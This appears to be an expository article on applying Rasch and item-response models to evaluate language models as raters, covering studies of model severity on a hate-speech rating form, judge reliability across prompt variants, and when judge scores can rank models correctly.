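Suppose a form has one item of difficulty 0, scored 0, 1 or 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1, and a text has a level of 0.5. For a rater of severity 0, the two steps have log-odds of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The weights for scores 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 1, $e^{1.5}$ = 4.48 and $e^{1.5-0.5}$ = 2.72. A rater of severity −1 is one logit more generous, which raises the log-odds of both steps by one.

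| Severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |
| −1 | 3% | 37% | 60% | 1.57 |

The two raters differ by 0.36 points on this text. On a text at level 3, their expected scores are 1.88 and 1.95, a difference of 0.08, because both are close to the top of the scale. A constant difference in severity therefore doesn't produce a constant difference in scores, and subtracting the average difference would overcorrect the best texts.

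Raters can also have the same severity but different thresholds. The next table compares the first rater with one who gives more 1s because their thresholds are −2 and 2.

| Thresholds | Text at level −2 | Text at level 0 | Text at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

Again the averages match and the correlation is 1, yet the raters agree only on the middle text.

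The model's main attraction is that it separates texts from raters. If one rater scores two texts on the same item, subtracting one equation from the other leaves $\theta_1 - \theta_2$. The severity, difficulty and threshold cancel, so the comparison does not depend on the rater. This is true only where the model holds, which analysts can test by adding a term for a particular combination, such as one rater with one item, and checking whether it differs from zero.

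The equations don't fix the origin of the scale, because adding 1 to every text's level and to every rater's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged. To compare people with model judges, an analyst has to put both on one scale, for instance by holding the text levels at values estimated from human ratings.

### Nine models and a hate-speech form

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this approach on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The rating form's ten items range from the mildest, on negative sentiment, disrespect and insult, to the most severe, on dehumanizing a group, calling for violence against it and calling for mass killing. Nine items have five response options, and an overall question about hate speech has three. The corpus's developers had designed the form with Rasch methods, so a tested human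 scale already existed.

Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same items with identical wording. The weakest was the older Llama 3.3 70B. Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, without fixing anything at human values. The comments fell in nearly the same order on this scale as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

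The items didn't line up as well. The milder ones had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one. Relative to the other items, the overall hate-speech question got high ratings more easily from models than from people. Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the two scales at the sentiment item. If that item works differently for models than for people, every other item's position would shift, but the spacing between items would stay the same.

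### Disordered thresholds

On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before. If the threshold for "agree" is higher than the one for "strongly agree", "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models' thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status each had one step out of order, and dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order.

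Agreement statistics showed little sign of this. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among people and among the models, then the average weighted kappa between each model and the median human answer.

| Item | Among people | Among models | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dehumanization | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
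| Hate speech overall | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models agreed well with each other on dehumanization and violence despite the disordered thresholds, but less well on genocide. On the overall hate-speech question, they agreed with each other much more than people did, but they matched people less than on any other item.

Human ratings can produce disordered thresholds too. The human scale merges response options on eight of the ten items, and reduces dehumanization, violence and genocide to two options each. The corpus's developers merged the genocide options because the thresholds from people's ratings were faulty. Five degrees of agreement may be too many for a question such as whether a comment calls for mass killing. The models' disordered thresholds show that the five-point version doesn't work for models, but not that models differ from people.

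### Severity, item by item

To compare models with people directly, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment levels and item difficulties at their human values and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. They used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a severity of −0.18, while GPT-OSS 120B had a severity of −0.76. For a rater with severity −0.76, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are 2.1 times those for a rater with severity 0.

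Across 33 models, severity rose with general capability (a correlation of 0.52), so stronger models tended to flag less and to be closer to people in severity. The stronger models also tend to be newer and to reason before they answer, and the data can't separate the effects of capability, age and reasoning.

Model judges don't always differ from human raters in the same direction. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge was stricter than the human raters on the English essays. On a hatefulness scale, though, low severity means that a judge readily sees hatefulness, which many would call strictness in a moderator. Whether low severity means leniency or strictness therefore depends on what the scale measures.

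A single severity figure also hides differences between items. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each of the 90 combinations of model and item, and 30 were significant. Chance would produce about nine at p < 0.1, the loosest level they mark. All nine models were more likely to give a high rating on the overall hate-speech question than their general severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

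These terms are relative to a model's own severity. A model with a severity of −0.5 and a term of +0.3 for genocide still flags genocide more readily than people do, but by a smaller margin than for everything else. On some comments, though, the models were more reluctant than people. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, and 65 percent of the human raters called it dehumanizing, compared with 22 percent of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of each group called it violent, but 75 percent of people and only 11 percent of models said it called for mass killing.

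Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe items more literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a group. They suspect that safety training causes the second tendency, but didn't test this. A correction for overall severity would not remove these differences between items.

### Question order and target groups

The models answered all ten items in one reply, so earlier items could affect later ones. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, which put the genocide item first, most models became less likely to flag. The change was significant for the four least capable models, including GPT-OSS 120B. Its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50 percent chance to about 35 percent.

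That is a shift of 0.61 logits, which would move GPT-OSS 120B from −0.76 to about −0.15. Most of its apparent difference from people therefore depends on the order of the questions. Asking each item in a separate request left the models in a similar order of severity (rank correlation 0.85), but MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

Sachdeva and Boudol last tested whether a model's severity depended on whom a comment was about. On the 5,990 comments, they estimated a separate adjustment for each pairing of the nine models with 14 target groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. The more capable models also generally flagged comments about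 Black people less readily, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant adjustments.

These are failures of invariance in the strict sense, since two comments that human ratings place at the same level get different expected ratings from a model depending on the group they target. They don't show whether the model or the human ratings are biased. If people underrate hostility towards Muslims, a model that rated every group evenly would seem to overrate it. Even a small difference can also be statistically significant when each estimate can draw on thousands of ratings.

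The study covers one subject, mostly in English, and its texts are people's comments rather than the model outputs that judges usually score. Each model rated each comment once, at temperature 1 where the setting was available. Sachdeva and Boudol think repeated runs would hardly change the standard errors with so many comments. This is more convincing for the set of 5,990 comments than for the 70 used for the severity, item and order results. Kimi K2.5 refused to rate 1.7 percent of the comments in the larger set and Gemini refused 0.7 percent, and those comments may have been among the worst.

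### Prompt variants as test questions

Junhyuk Choi, Sohhyung Park and colleagues used a different model from the same field in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. *Item response theory* is the general name for models that explain answers by hidden traits and properties of the questions. In their *graded response model*, a judge forms an impression of a text equal to its quality plus random noise, and the score depends on which band the impression falls into. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function,

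$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \sigma\big(a_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

The cut points $\beta_{pk}$ separate the bands. The *discrimination* $a_p$ is high when there is little noise, so the judge sharply separates good texts from bad ones. The Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, which in effect sets $a_p$ to 1 for every judge.

Each "question" $p$ is a version of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. A text keeps the same $\theta$ across versions. Choi and colleagues ran seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperature 0 on summaries, conversations, *HelpSteer2* responses and generated images.

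The first check was for consistency, using two measures. One is how much the variation in estimated quality among texts with the same score changes from one prompt version to another, and a change of up to 10 percent passes. The other is *marginal reliability*, the share of variance in the quality estimates that doesn't come from estimation error, and a value of at least 0.70 passes. On SummEval, only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed both. The paper describes reliability on SummEval as consistently high, at 0.81 to 0.94, but its results show four of the seven judges between 0.55 and 0.66 for factual consistency.

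Some of the instability may come from the prompts. The instructions in the appendix's SummEval prompt set a scale from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), but the reply format allows 1 to 5. For three criteria, the prompt for conversations has a 1–5 scale in the instructions and 1–3 in the reply format.

More detailed definitions tended to make the conversation scores vary less across prompt versions. The variation in GPT-4o's naturalness scores fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when step-by-step reasoning was added. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised the reliability of naturalness scores from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

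A judge can be highly reliable without measuring what people measure. The image judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores were almost uncorrelated with human scores. For text, the correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues plotted the judges' quality estimates against the human scores to see what kind of mismatch this was. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimates rose with the human score, though at different rates. They call this a *calibration mismatch*, which rescaling might partly fix. For the visual quality of some edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. They call this a *validity gap* because the judge may be responding to a different quality, and rescaling would not help.

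These plots are more informative than the study's two summary figures for human alignment. One of those figures measures the distance between the distribution of a judge's quality estimates and the human distribution. It doesn't match texts one by one, so a judge that ranked every text backwards could still do well. The method also gives the estimates for both judges and people a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a judge scored everything a point lower than people did, the cut points would shift to account for most of the difference, and the estimates would barely change. The distance is therefore a poor test of severity. Testing severity requires a shared scale, such as the one Sachdeva and Boudol fixed at human values.

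### What judge scores alone can't settle

Developers often rank models by judge scores without any human ratings. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can give the right order, assuming unlimited answers and therefore no sampling error.

With two levels, such as pass and fail, an imperfect judge can be enough. Suppose it passes a share $a$ of good answers and a smaller share $b$ of bad ones. A model whose answers are good a share $\pi$ of the time then has a pass rate of

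$$b + (a-b)\,\pi$$

If the judge does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for every model, this rises with $\pi$ whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the pass rates put the models in the right order. Vossler and colleagues prove a similar result for judges that treat their own answers differently, but their result requires at least two judges and four models.

With three levels, this no longer works. Suppose a judge gives model A twenty 1s, sixty 2s and twenty 3s, and model B thirty 1s, forty 2s and thirty 3s. Both models average 2.0. The table shows what the true scores would be under two kinds of error.

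| Judge's error | A's true 1s, 2s, 3s | A's average | B's true 1s, 2s, 3s | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives half of the true 3s a 2 | 20, 40, 40 | 2.2 | 30, 10, 60 | 2.3 |
| Gives half of the true 1s a 2 | 40, 40, 20 | 1.8 | 60, 10, 30 | 1.7 |

B is better in the first case and A in the second, yet the judge's scores are identical, because a 2 from this judge can mean either a good answer or a bad one. On a two-level scale, all the models lie on a single line, and the unknown error rates only stretch or shift it, so the models keep their order. With three levels, two models can differ in two ways at once, and the error rates determine how much each difference counts, so their order can change.

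More answers from the same judge don't help, and Vossler and colleagues show that adding judges doesn't solve the problem in general. Solving it requires outside information, such as human scores for some answers or a justified belief about which errors the judge makes. The Rasch model avoids the problem partly by assuming that severity, difficulty and thresholds can describe every error.

The ambiguity matters less when models are far apart. Vossler and colleagues re-estimated rankings on five benchmarks while letting the judges' error rates differ between models by increasing amounts. The new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the originals on SummEval, MT-Bench and GPQA, a set of science questions. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which has three levels and closely matched models, and to 0.77 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU Pro, where answers are either right or wrong.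 So a two-level scale protects a ranking only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, which is itself a form of invariance.

Ordinary error bars leave out uncertainty about the judges. On Omni-MATH, 95 percent intervals from resampling the questions contained the reference rank for only 37 percent of models. Intervals that accounted for uncertainty about the judges contained it for 74 percent, still well short of 95. Vossler and colleagues deliberately used weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for this benchmark and the two sets of exam questions, so stronger judges may do better.

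### Poor fit as evidence

Choi and colleagues rejected the partial credit model, a Rasch model, because it assumes that every item discriminates equally well, which is restrictive when prompts differ in sensitivity. A noisy judge's scores rise slowly with quality, so they are too high for bad texts and too low for good ones. A Rasch model would describe such a judge with a single severity figure, which would be wrong for both the bad texts and the good ones.

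Sachdeva and Boudol defend the restriction. They argue that in the Rasch tradition, poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the thing being measured, and analysts shouldn't adjust the model to remove it. If each rater has a separate slope $a_j$, subtracting the equations for two texts leaves $a_j(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, so the comparison still depends on the rater. A model with slopes may describe the ratings better, but it can fit well even when invariance doesn't hold.

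The defence works only if analysts check and report the model's fit, because a severity estimate from a badly fitting model can mislead. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), which compares models' questionnaire answers with people's, lists the usual checks. Each category needs at least 10 observations, the average level of respondents should rise from one category to the next, and the thresholds should be in order. The *infit* and *outfit* statistics, which compare the size of the errors with what the model predicts, should be near 1, and the study sets a limit of 1.30 for each category. A judge whose scores cluster can fail the first check, since a judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 provides no data on where those categories begin.

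The study then fixed the item difficulties and thresholds at the values estimated from the human data and scored both groups with them. It also fixed only the thresholds and estimated new difficulties for the models. Comparing the two can help show whether a mismatch comes from the items or from the use of the categories.

The errors in a rating-scale model's predictions can be useful in themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues fitted two many-facet Rasch models to SummEval ratings, one for eight people and one for 17 small open language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven larger judges. The researchers also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from the Rasch models' predictions.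 These errors had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and judges in both comparisons.

The judges and people also made their large errors on different criteria. The researchers counted a rating task as hard for a group when its error was above that group's median. By this measure, 75 percent of the factual-consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51 percent were hard for people. For coherence, 35 percent were hard for the judges and 57 percent for people. The researchers suggest giving human raters the cases that are easy for people but hard for the judges. They found that features of the article and summary could partly predict which cases these were.

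But a large error can have several causes. The model gives each summary a single quality level for all four criteria, so a fluent, well-organised summary with a false claim will fit badly even if every rater notices the claim. With only three or eight people per summary, the human errors are also noisy, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Comparing one half of the human raters with the other would show the highest correlation to expect.
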